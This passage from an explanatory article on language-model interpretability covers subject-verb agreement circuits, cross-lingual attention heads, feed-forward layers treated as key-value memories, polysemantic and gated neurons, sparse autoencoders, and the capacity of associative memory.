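However, when the researchers added an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", the circuit's sufficiency fell to 42%, though the model still agreed correctly. The neurons that choose the verb may work only directly after a noun phrase, in which case the model must use others after an adverb. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) reported a somewhat similar result: two distinct mechanisms for agreement, depending on the structure of the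 sentence. A single circuit in Pythia-1b covers more structures than that result might suggest, but evidently not all.

In every row of the table, the subject is also the first noun in the sentence, so a rule like "agree with the first noun" would do as well as real syntax. The best evidence against this rule comes from a variation that puts another noun first, such as "At the office, the guard near the doctors". The model still made the verb agree with the subject, and the circuit was 85% sufficient.

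The circuit doesn't explain how attention head 13-7 picks out the right noun, which is arguably the most important step for the question of whether attention follows grammar. The plural detectors respond to plural nouns in general, so they presumably also respond to "cabinets" in "The key to the cabinets". Something in the queries and keys of 13-7, or in the layers below, has to favour the subject's mark over the distractor's. Yao and colleagues' pairs differ only in the number of the subject, so patching between them can't reveal how this works.

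Agreement may also be harder to isolate in other models. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, looked for a set of attention heads in GPT-2 Small that could handle agreement alone, when the other heads' outputs were replaced with outputs from random prompts. For single names ("Alice walks"), 12 heads scored 65%, close to the full model's 70%. For plural subjects ("Alice and Bob walk"), 23 heads scored 53%, barely better than guessing, while the full model scored 88%. The study was small, and Africa warns that the search, which added heads one at a time, may have missed combinations that work.

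### One direction for number

Attention head 13-7 in Pythia-1b produces a vector of 256 numbers before the final matrix is applied. Yao and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a single direction in that space that controls the verb. This method trains the direction so that swapping only that part of the vector between two sentences changes the prediction as much as possible. The direction is 71% necessary and 71% sufficient, slightly more than the whole attention head (67% and 68%). Patching or ablating the other 255 dimensions has almost no effect on agreement.

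However, a trained method can overfit. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* applied the same method to Pythia 1B and found that the learned directions worked much less well on sentences with new words and new templates. The problem was milder for single attention heads, where Yao and colleagues applied the method, but they tested their direction only on new sentences of the same type as the training sentences.

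An earlier study that needed no such training gives more reassuring evidence. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied a different model, Google's small open Gemma 2B, in English and Spanish. Activation patching pointed to one attention head, by coincidence also numbered 13-7. They then ran a principal component analysis on the head's outputs. This method finds the directions in which the outputs vary most, without using singular or plural labels. The first direction clearly separated singular from plural subjects in both languages.

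One neuron in the next feed-forward layer responds to this signal. Gemma's neurons can take large negative values as well as positive ones. This neuron's value is positive after plural subjects, which makes "are" and "were" more likely, and negative after singular subjects, which makes "is" and "has" more likely.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà then took the direction they had found with English sentences and added it to the attention head's output while the model processed Spanish ones. After a singular subject, the plural verb became more likely than the singular, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. The other likely next words stayed mostly the same. In one example, "son" and "eran" ("are" and "were") replaced "es" and "era" ("is" and "was"), while words like "de" and "en" remained among the most likely. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also found an attention head with the same role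 in two related models, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B.

### Agreement in 29 languages

English and Spanish are fairly similar, so the overlap between them might not extend to less similar languages. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* compared 29 languages in six models from five families: BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The verb changes with the person or number of the subject in 24 of the languages, but not in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish. English is in between, because only the third person singular has its own ending ("she speaks").

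The researchers patched the output of one attention head at a time, for instance from a prompt with "he" into a prompt with "I". Their main measure is essentially Yao and colleagues' sufficiency, applied to a single attention head. They used it to map how much each attention head matters in each model and language, then correlated the maps of different languages within the same model.

Among languages that inflect their verbs, the correlation averaged 0.59 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.69, depending on the grammatical persons compared. Many of the same attention heads therefore matter in different languages, but the overlap is far from complete.

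Swedish verbs don't change to agree with their subject ("jag talar", "han talar"), so for comparisons with such languages the study used a looser measure, the change in the score of the correct form. On this measure, inflecting languages resembled each other much more than they resembled non-inflecting ones. In all six models, the maps for English were closer to those of the inflecting languages when the verb needed its "-s" than when it didn't.

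The paper concludes that models share attention heads when languages require the same grammatical operation. This seems plausible, and the shift within English supports it, but noise could also explain part of the pattern. If the verb has the same form for both subjects, patching has little to restore, so the map may be mostly noise and therefore correlate poorly with any other map.

The prompts are also quite artificial. They have the form "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", translated into each language, and the study kept only those that the model answered correctly. Because the pronoun comes right before the verb and there is no distractor, the model doesn't have to work out which word is the subject. The study therefore tests how models choose an ending, but provides little evidence about how they find the subject in an ordinary sentence.

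A different method gives a similar result. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda et al., 2025) selected the 1% of individual residual stream entries that best separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Subject-verb agreement shared more of these entries with other kinds of agreement, such as between "these" and "books", than with unrelated grammar. In a Gemma model tested on subject-verb agreement in 57 languages, languages with more similar syntax shared more entries. For agreement in general, the overlap was only about 10% between English and Russian and 2% between English and Chinese, compared with 1% expected by chance. Much of what these models do for agreement appears to be specific to each language.

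### Word order in translation

Researchers have traced other grammatical choices besides agreement to single attention heads. *Separating Syntax from Language* studied how models order words when they translate. Suppose the model is translating "I saw the green car" into French and has reached "J'ai vu la". The next word should be the noun, "voiture", because the French adjective for "green" follows its noun. In a second run, the model translates "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, where the adjective comes first, so the word after the article should be "rode" ("red").

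Copying the internal state from the Dutch run into the French one can change the word order, the language or the meaning, and the next word shows which. In Llama 3, copying the state at an early layer changed nothing. From layer 14, the most likely next word was "verte", French for "green". The model was still writing French about a green car, but it now put the adjective first, as in Dutch. From layer 17 the word was "groene", Dutch for "green", and from layer 19 it was "rode", Dutch for "red". The model evidently settles the word order before the language, and the language before the content. The same sequence appeared in eight of the nine combinations of model and construction.

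The researchers separately patched each attention head in the layer where the word order changed. Attention head 14-25 stood out in Llama 3, as did 15-0 in Aya Expanse. Both affected the word order much more than the language. In mGPT, several heads shared the effect, and the strongest of them also affected the language.

These effects are small in absolute terms. Even with the whole state at the best layer, the average probability of words like "verte" rose by only about 0.1 in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse and 0.02 in mGPT. The researchers also replaced the output of the strongest attention head with its average from another target language. The balance between noun and adjective shifted more if that language had a different word order than if it had the same one, which suggests that the head responds to word order and not to which language it is. This difference was weaker in Aya Expanse, and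 it disappeared in both Aya Expanse and Llama 3 when they translated into German.

These attention heads may also not represent word order itself. The test only shows whether the next word will be an adjective or a noun, so a head that signaled only "an adjective comes next" would pass without representing anything about the structure of the phrase.

### Looking at the subject and carrying its number

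The treebank tests of 2019 measured which words attention heads attend to, but a head can attend to a word without passing on much information from it. Patching measures what information a head passes on and whether the model uses it.

The clearest case is Gemma 2B, where attention head 13-7 writes the subject's number and has the largest effect on the verb, yet spreads its attention broadly over the sentence. Head 17-4 focuses on the subject noun but has a smaller effect. Ferrando and Costa-jussà weighted their attention maps by what each token contributes to the output, so large attention weights on short vectors probably don't explain the difference. A treebank test would identify 17-4, not 13-7, as the head specialized for subjects.

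An attention head can carry the subject's number without focusing on the subject because information about the number spreads to other words. By the middle layers of Gemma 2B, words in the relative clause after the subject have received information from it. In the fully trained Pythia-1b, attention head 13-7 gets about half as much of the number signal from the preposition ("to") as from the subject noun. The two attention heads that did this job early in training got almost all of the signal from the noun. As training went on, the main route from subject to verb became less direct, while agreement stayed about as good. In the 29-language study, the attention heads that mattered most for inflected verbs gave only about 29% of their attention to the pronoun.

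A low score for subjects, like BERT-base's, doesn't mean that a model is bad at agreement, because information about the subject's grammatical number can reach the verb through other words. These patching studies used only left-to-right models, so whether this happens in BERT is an open question.

The newer work confirms that a few specific attention heads can move grammatical information that the model then uses, but it leaves most of the original findings untested. None of these experiments intervened on BERT's attention heads for objects, determiners or possessives, and nobody scored attention head 13-7 in Pythia-1b against a treebank. It isn't obvious how to score it, because the head acts before the model has produced the verb, so the link runs from "cabinet" to "keys". Universal Dependencies would label that link a noun modifier, and the Stanford scheme has no direct link between the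 two words.

It is also unclear how far models handle other grammatical rules the way they handle agreement. In *Fine-Grained Analysis*, strengthening the three attention heads that help Pythia 1B with sentences like "I know what she cooked" also improved subject-verb agreement, but only across a distractor. These heads may therefore help with structure more generally. One of them, 7-6, is also among the five most important attention heads for agreement in Yao and colleagues' results. But for "any" and "ever", which need something like a negation or a question earlier in the sentence, the same study found no mechanism shared across constructions.

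## In what sense is a feed-forward layer a memory?

The agreement circuit in Pythia-1b starts with feed-forward neurons that respond to plural nouns and ends with others that raise the score of "is" or "are". Each neuron works a little like an entry in a lookup table, in that certain inputs activate it and it then adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Calling the whole layer a memory extends this description to all of its neurons.

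### A sum over neurons

The sum $\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$ weights each memory value $v_i$ by how well the input $x$ matches the memory key $k_i$. The coefficient $f(x \cdot k_i)$ is the neuron's activation.

Suppose the vectors have only two entries, $f$ is ReLU, and the layer has three neurons with memory keys $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$. For the input $(2,1)$, the dot products are 2, 1 and −2. ReLU replaces the −2 with 0, so the output is $2v_1 + v_2$. The first memory key matches the input best, so its memory value, $v_1$, gets twice the weight of $v_2$.

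The comparison with memory comes from memory networks, an older design that looks up stored items with a softmax:

$$\mathrm{MN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} p_i\, v_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(x \cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(x \cdot k_j)}$$

With the same input and keys, the coefficients are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. They always add up to 1, so a better match for one stored item lowers the share of the others. A feed-forward layer computes each neuron's coefficient independently, so an input can match hundreds of memory keys strongly, or none at all. If it matches none, a ReLU layer adds only its constant term. An attention head's coefficients can't all be zero, which is probably why so many of BERT's heads attend mostly to the separator token.

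In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) pointed out that replacing the ReLU in a feed-forward layer with a softmax turns the layer into attention over a fixed set of vectors. They built a model with no separate feed-forward layers, in which each attention head could attend to both the tokens of the text and 1,024 or more trained key-value pairs that were the same for every text. When predicting Wikipedia text one character at a time, the small version scored 1.01 bits per character, compared with 1.02 for a similar Transformer of the same size (lower is better).

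Without the fixed pairs, their larger model did poorly. It also did worse when they kept separate feed-forward layers and only replaced ReLU with a softmax, so the two formulas aren't fully interchangeable in practice. The experiment shows that stored key-value pairs can replace a feed-forward layer, but, as Geva and colleagues noted, it reveals little about what the layers of an ordinary Transformer store.

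### The formula fits any network of this shape

Any two-layer network, even one with random weights, can be written as a sum over neurons, so the formula is not evidence that a layer stores anything. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the same sum to study neurons involved in arithmetic, where a layer might be calculating an answer instead of retrieving one. Whether a layer stores something depends on whether its trained memory keys match recognisable patterns, and whether the memory values contain something useful to add when they do.

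The division into neurons isn't arbitrary, however, because the function $f$ acts on each neuron separately. Mixing the neurons before applying $f$ would change what the layer computes. The entries of the layer's output vector have no such special status. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested how much this matters for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They ranked units by their estimated effect on the verb, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced the activations of the rest with averages.

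Preserving the model's preference for the right verb took about a hundred times fewer neurons than entries of the layers' output vectors. With a better ranking method, about 200 neurons were nearly enough, out of almost 460,000 in the model. A neuron is counted separately at each token, and the attention heads kept running. This is good evidence that the neuron is a sensible unit for studying these layers, whether or not "memory" is the right word for it.

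### What makes a neuron active?

Geva and colleagues studied the memory keys of a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They sampled ten neurons per layer, 160 in all, and computed each neuron's coefficient on every beginning of every sentence in the model's training text, which has over 100 million tokens. The beginnings of "She cooked fish", for instance, are "She", "She cooked" and the whole sentence.

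Graduate students in language processing then read the 25 beginnings with the highest coefficients for each neuron. They described every pattern shared by at least three of the 25 and classified each one as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a common topic. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the beginnings fitted at least one pattern. The table shows one example from each of five layers.

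| Layer | What the strongest examples have in common | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The last word is "substitutes" | Shallow |
| 6 | They are about the military and end in "base" or "bases" | Both |
| 10 | Something is part of a larger group | Semantic |
| 13 | They end partway through a range of times | Semantic |
| 16 | They are about television programmes | Semantic |

Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9 and semantic ones in layers 10 to 16. In layer 5, for instance, 21 of one neuron's 25 strongest examples end with the word "press". In some, "press" means pushing a button, in others journalists, and in one a wrestling move. The neuron apparently responds to the word regardless of its meaning. But one example ends with "news", so meaning may also play a small part.

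In a second experiment, which needed no human judgement, the researchers took the strongest examples for each of 1,600 neurons, deleted the first token, the last token or a random one, and measured how much the neuron's coefficient changed. Deleting the last token had the largest effect, though less so in the upper layers. This fits the idea that lower layers respond to the latest word and upper layers to the wider context.

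The annotation is weaker evidence than it appears. Annotators were looking for patterns and needed only three matching examples out of 25 to count one. One person judged each neuron, and the study had no control with random memory keys. The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron could mean that a neuron's examples are rich in structure or that the neuron responds to several different things.

### Does the memory value predict what comes next?

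If a feed-forward layer stores associations, a neuron's memory value should be related to the inputs that activate the neuron. Geva and colleagues projected every memory value onto the vocabulary and compared its top-ranked token with the word that followed the input that activated the neuron most strongly. If that input was "a ship of the" and the next word was "line", for example, the memory value should rank "line" highest.

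In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the rate rose, reaching 3.5%. Picking a token at random from the vocabulary of about 270,000 would match 0.0004% of the time, so the upper layers matched thousands of times more often. But this baseline is very easy to beat, because "the" alone makes up roughly one word in twenty of English text, and a memory value that favours a common word will sometimes match by chance. Pairing each memory key with the memory value of a different neuron in the same layer would have been a better control.

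The match rate is also a strict measure, because it counts only the top token and only one example. The true next word's rank among all the tokens improved steadily towards the upper layers.

They also picked out the 100 memory values that put the most probability on a single token, and 97 of these were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, that token was the next word in at least one of the neuron's 50 strongest examples. A few neurons had a much higher match rate. One in layer 15 gives the most probability to "part", which was the next word in 92% of its strongest examples, as in "in large part". Neurons like this seem to store an association between a phrase and the word that completes it, but they are the clearest cases the study found and aren't typical.

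The poor results in the lower layers might reflect the known weakness of vocabulary projection there. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained several 12-layer models similar to GPT-2 small and measured the angle between each feed-forward layer's output and the direction of the model's final prediction. An output at 90 degrees would push neither towards that prediction nor away from it. The angle stayed near 85 degrees until the last four layers, then fell to about 55. These measurements are of whole layers, not single neurons, but they fit the pattern Geva and colleagues found. Lower layers seem to write information mainly for later layers to use, which a test based on the next word would miss.

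### Hundreds of memories at once

A feed-forward layer returns a mixture of entries, whereas an ordinary lookup returns one. Geva and colleagues ran the model on 4,000 sentence beginnings that it hadn't seen in training and found that a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, so the layer was summing roughly 400 to 2,000 memory values.

A weighted sum of memory values can give its highest score to a word that no single memory value scores highest. Suppose one memory value gives "tea" a score of 3, "coffee" 2 and "juice" 0, while another gives "tea" 0, "coffee" 2 and "juice" 3. If both coefficients are 1, the sum gives "coffee" 4 and the other words 3, so "coffee" ranks first even though neither memory value ranks it first. In every layer, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual memory value in at least 68% of cases.

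Among the cases where at least one memory value agreed with the layer, 60% involved a very common word such as "the" or "of", and 43% had an input of fewer than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may store very common patterns, while less predictable text requires a combination of neurons.

When a feed-forward layer adds its output to the residual stream, the stream's top prediction usually stays the same. When it changes, it rarely becomes the layer's own top prediction. More often it becomes a word that neither the stream nor the layer had ranked first. About a third of the model's final predictions already rank first after the first few layers, so much of the later layers' work is adjusting an existing prediction.

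This matters for the strong claim that a fact is stored in a small set of weights. If hundreds of neurons contribute to each output, a word can be the top prediction even if no neuron stores it as an answer. Compact storage is still possible, though, since most of the active neurons may have little effect on that word.

### Groups of words instead of single answers

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) looked for a common theme among the 30 top-scoring tokens for each memory value, rather than checking for one correct next word.

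The effect of a single neuron on the prediction has a simple form. If $x$ is the residual stream, $m_i$ is the neuron's coefficient and $e_w$ is the row of the unembedding for token $w$, then

$$p(w \mid x + m_i v_i) \;\propto\; \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$$

The neuron multiplies each token's probability by a factor, and the model rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The score $e_w \cdot v_i$ depends only on trained weights, so whenever the coefficient is positive, a memory value favours the same tokens in the same order, and the input determines only how strongly it favours them.

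The researchers annotated 160 memory values from the Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2. A theme had to cover at least four tokens. As a control, the annotators looked at random vectors with the same average and spread as the real ones. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the top tokens belonged to a theme, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%.

A fair amount of the apparent meaning is therefore due to chance. In the Wikipedia model, all the themes in the random vectors were names, which make up a large part of the model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, chance explains less of the themes based on meaning, which covered 24.9% of the tokens from the real vectors and only 4% of those from the random ones.

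Some of the themes are grammatical. One memory value in GPT-2 favours "which", "whose" and "whom", and others in the Wikipedia model favour pronouns or adverbs ending in "-ly". Other themes are topical, such as a GPT-2 value that favours "coffee", "tea" and "soda". A feed-forward layer evidently helps select words by grammatical category as well as by topic, so it stores more than knowledge about the world.

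The themes appeared in all layers, including the lower ones where the earlier test found almost no matches. Both results can hold because a memory value that favours drinks in general can have a clear theme without predicting the particular next word, and its effect may be too small to show in the final prediction. The combined outputs of whole layers were harder to interpret than single memory values. When themes consisting of very common words or punctuation were excluded, only 19.7% of the top tokens for these combined outputs belonged to a theme in the Wikipedia model and 11.8% in GPT-2.

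The first study suggested that feed-forward layers might work by vetoing the leading candidate. The second found more evidence of promotion than of vetoing. It examined the ten neurons with the largest effect in a layer when a word rose to first place for good and when the leading word lost its place. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the strongest push averaged 8.5 for a rising word and 4.0 for a falling one. For the falling word, the average over all ten neurons was close to zero. Words seem to lose their lead mostly because others overtake them, except in the last few layers, where some neurons push the leading word down strongly.

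They also hand-picked ten memory values in GPT-2 that favour words like "safe" and "thank", and held their coefficients at 3. On 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rising from 21.7 to 25.3. When software chose ten non-toxic memory values instead, the toxic share fell only to 52.7%.

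The intervention shows that these vectors can steer the output in roughly the direction their top tokens suggest. It is weaker evidence about what the neurons normally do, because all ten would rarely stay that active without it.

### Neurons with several meanings

Both studies describe a neuron by the top of a ranking, either the inputs that activate it most or the tokens it promotes most. The rest of the ranking could look quite different. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), the inputs that activated a neuron most often suggested one simple concept, but the concept changed with the collection of text. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top inputs from one collection suggested song titles, while those from another collection, 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, were unrelated to song titles.

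The first study of memory keys used only Wikipedia articles, so it may have the same problem. A neuron that seems to detect television programmes in those articles might respond to something else in computer code or conversation, neither of which the researchers tested.

Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In a small language model described on Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that polysemantic neurons often occur in the same layer as neurons that respond to a single thing, and that neurons in the first feed-forward layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic.

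*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives a plausible reason. The researchers searched for neurons that respond to compound words whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "prime factors". Some neurons looked specific, but on a wider range of text they responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. A layer with a few thousand neurons can't give every useful phrase its own neuron, so if it distinguishes many more phrases than it has neurons, most neurons must respond to more than one.

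A model can still tell the phrases apart by combining neurons. Suppose one neuron responds to "prime factors" and "guitar solo", another to "prime factors" and "tax return", and a third to "prime factors" and "polar bear". Only "prime factors" activates all three. If all three memory values promote the right continuation, their contributions add up, while everything else they promote gets only a third of the support. The association is then stored in the combination, and a researcher who looks at any one neuron would see a confusing mixture.

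### What gating changes

The models in Geva and colleagues' two studies use ReLU or the similar function GELU, with one memory key per neuron. Most large models now use gated feed-forward layers, as Llama does, following a design from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with gated layers.

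The layer's output is still a weighted sum of memory values, but the coefficient of neuron $i$ is now $\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$, where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the neuron's two sets of input weights. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) treats one set as the memory key and the other as a gate that strengthens or weakens the response.

A gated neuron can also subtract its memory value, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add it or leave it out. For a neuron with $g = (1,0)$ and $u = (0,1)$, the input $(2,1)$ gives a coefficient of $\mathrm{SiLU}(2) \times 1$, or about 1.76. The input $(2,-1)$ gives about −1.76, so the neuron subtracts its memory value. The input $(-2,1)$ gives only about −0.24, because SiLU is close to zero for most negative numbers.

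In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe a neuron in the open model OLMo-7B whose activation can be negative or positive. When the context concerns time and the model isn't yet predicting "when", the activation is negative and makes "when" more likely. In contexts unrelated to time, the activation is positive and makes "when" less likely. A list of the neuron's top tokens would show only half of this behaviour.

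In most of the neurons Gerstner and Schütze studied, the two sets of input weights are nearly at right angles. Both sets can still detect the same thing, because an input like $(1,1)$ partly matches both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. They call this double checking. A neuron that requires both matches responds to a narrower range of inputs than one that requires a single match, so gating may make responses more precise.

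They also compared what neurons read with what they write, using the weights of 12 gated models. In Llama 3.2 3B, about a quarter of the neurons write along a direction that at least roughly resembles one they read, rising to about half in layers 7 to 11. Most of these strengthen a signal that is already present, usually with some change. Neurons in the last few layers tend more towards weakening the signal they detect. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) had already reported that paired memory keys and values are similar in GPT-2, which has no gates.

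A neuron that writes back almost exactly what it detects would be an amplifier, and calling it a memory would be misleading. Gerstner and Schütze found few neurons that extreme. The typical neuron of this kind seems to add something related to what it detects. For example, it might respond to Ireland and write something about Dublin. This is closer to an association, though the weights alone can't show that the content is factual.

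The details of the findings about older models may therefore not apply to gated models. In GPT-2, neurons that weaken what they detect are mostly in the earlier layers, while in the gated models they are mostly in the later ones. The conclusion that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting words also needs retesting, since a gated neuron can demote a word as easily as promote it.

### Neurons compared with sparse autoencoders

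Mixed neurons led many researchers to look for better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. It approximates each vector as a sum of a few "features" chosen from many thousands:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}})\, W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A later article on Transformer Circuits Thread explains that training penalises both reconstruction errors and large feature activations, so that only a few features are active at a time.

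The SAE formula has the same form as that of an ungated feed-forward layer, with the columns of $W_{\text{enc}}$ as memory keys and the rows of $W_{\text{dec}}$ as memory values. But an SAE is trained to reconstruct a vector from only a few parts, while a feed-forward layer is trained to help the model predict the next token.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) uses this similarity to compare feed-forward layers directly with SAEs. It treats each neuron as a feature and evaluates these features with SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. It also tests a version that keeps only the ten most active neurons for each token, and a control with random weights. The table shows three of the measures for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Higher is better for all three.

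| Measure | Model | All neurons | Ten strongest neurons | SAE | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic explanation | Gemma | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.679 |
| Automatic explanation | Llama | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Separating correlated properties | Gemma | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.170 | 0.004 |
| Separating correlated properties | Llama | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.219 | 0.053 |
| Share of variation reproduced | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
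| Share of variation reproduced | Llama | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

For the first measure, a language model reads texts that activate a feature, summarises what they have in common, and uses the summary to predict where else the feature will be active. Neurons score a little lower than SAE features. But random weights score nearly as well, so the useful range of the scale is small. In Gemma, neurons score only 0.03 above the random control, while the SAE scores 0.10 above it.

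Keeping only the ten strongest neurons nearly closes the gap, but those ten reproduce only 16% of the variation in the layer's output in Gemma and 24% in Llama. The easily explained activity therefore accounts for a small part of the layer's output, which again suggests that much of that output depends on many neurons at once.

The second measure tests whether researchers can remove one property, such as gender, without disturbing another that often goes with it, such as profession. SAEs did about four times as well as neurons, although Ye and colleagues warn that these scores are very unstable. Neurons did better on a test of redundancy, because SAEs sometimes split one simple concept across several features.

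The neurons and SAE features were equally hard to understand. One of the researchers looked at 50 randomly chosen neurons and 50 SAE features from Gemma, without knowing which were which, and judged each by the ten texts that activated it most. Only 14 of the neurons and 15 of the SAE features had a clear pattern. These numbers are rough because they come from one annotator and one layer, but they are far lower than in the first study of memory keys, where every neuron had a pattern. That study counted a pattern if just 3 of 25 examples shared it, and it used a smaller, ungated model. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

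Ye and colleagues also compared the neurons with the features of a transcoder, a sparse network trained to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. About 41% of the neurons had no transcoder feature with even a moderately similar output direction, and fewer than 6% had a very close match. The researchers couldn't tell whether the transcoder had separated mixed neurons into simpler parts or contained features that the original layer doesn't have.

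Interventions compare neurons with SAE features more fairly than human ratings do, because a neuron can matter to the model without making sense to a person. In experiments on subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found that small sets of neurons preserved the model's preference about as well as equally small sets of SAE features. This result is more favourable to neurons than the human ratings are, but it covers one grammatical rule in sentences built from templates, and a model has to distinguish far more facts than verb forms.

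## How many facts can feed-forward layers hold?

Counting gives a lower limit on the storage a model needs. Suppose it has to know $N$ facts, each with one of $M$ equally likely answers. There are $M^N$ possible sets of answers, so telling them apart takes

$$\log_2 M^N = N \log_2 M \ \text{bits.}$$

With 1,000 possible answers, each fact takes about 10 bits, so ten million facts take about 100 million bits. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that no model, whatever its design, can answer perfectly with fewer bits. At two bits per parameter, 100 million bits require 50 million parameters, slightly fewer than BERT-base has in its feed-forward layers.

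The limit assumes that the answers are random. Real facts are partly predictable. For example, someone called Kowalski is more likely than most people to come from Poland. A model can store predictable facts in fewer bits.

### One neuron per fact

The simplest design would give each fact its own neuron, with a memory key that matches "Canada" and "capital" and a memory value that promotes "Ottawa". Muse Glimmer, with about a million neurons, could then hold a million facts. But each of its neurons has about 20,000 weights. At two bits each, those weights can store 40,000 bits, enough for 4,000 facts of 10 bits each.

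In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) construct an even less efficient memory. Every subject, relation and answer has its own vector, at right angles to all the others, and every pair of a subject and an answer has three neurons. One neuron's memory key is the sum of the subject's vector and the vectors of all the relations linking the pair. That neuron's memory value is the answer's vector, and its activation is the square of the dot product between input and key.

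For the input "Canada" plus "capital", the neuron for Canada and Ottawa matches both parts. Its dot product is 2, so Ottawa scores 4. Paris scores 2, with 1 from the neuron for Canada and Paris, which matches only "Canada", and 1 from the neuron for France and Paris, which matches only "capital". Every other wrong answer also scores 2, so Ottawa has the highest score. The remaining two neurons of each trio recover the relation or the subject from the other two parts of the fact.

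With 1,000 subjects, 1,000 answers and 10 relations, this memory uses three million neurons for 10,000 facts. Huang and colleagues chose it because it is easy to analyse, and they note that a memory with overlapping vectors would need far fewer parameters. They kept the memory fixed and studied how attention learns to use it. In prompts like "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?", the model must infer the relation before it can recall the answer. Eight training examples were often enough for high accuracy.

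### Storing associations on top of one another

A space with $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ vectors at exact right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. Two random vectors of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.03, positive or negative.

The outer-product memory, which dates from the 1970s, makes use of this. It stores every association in one matrix by adding them up:

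$$W = \sum_{j=1}^{N} u_j k_j^\top, \qquad W k_i = u_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (k_j \cdot k_i)\, u_j$$

Here $k_j$ is the vector for a question, such as "What is the capital of Canada?", and $u_j$ is the vector for its answer. Multiplying the matrix by $k_i$ gives the right answer, $u_i$, plus interference from all the other associations. If the memory holds only the capitals of Canada and France, and their question vectors have a dot product of 0.03, multiplying by the Canada vector gives the vector for Ottawa plus 0.03 times the vector for Paris.

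With thousands of associations, the small errors add up. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* calculates that with $N$ associations in $d$ dimensions, the squared length of the error is about $N/d$ times that of the right answer, and concludes that recall is reliable only up to roughly $d$ associations. With 10,000 associations in 1,000 dimensions, the error is about three times as long as the right answer.

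That limit is too strict for a language model, which only has to give the right answer the highest score. The error points in a roughly random direction, so its dot product with any one answer vector is typically only $\sqrt{N}/d$, or 0.1 in this example. The largest of 10,000 such errors is about 0.4, while the right answer scores about 1. Nichani and colleagues prove that the matrix can store a number of associations proportional to $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

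Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact limit for random vectors as $d$ grows. The best possible matrix can store $N$ associations as long as

$$N \ln N < \frac{d^2}{2}.$$

For $d = 1{,}000$, that allows about 46,000 associations. They prove that the plain outer-product sum works up to $N \ln N = d^2/8$, or about 13,000. In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) explain why the plain sum stores fewer. Its scores for the right answers vary a lot, so their average has to be well above the highest wrong-answer scores to keep the lowest ones from falling below them. The best matrix instead raises each right answer's score just above the highest wrong-answer score.

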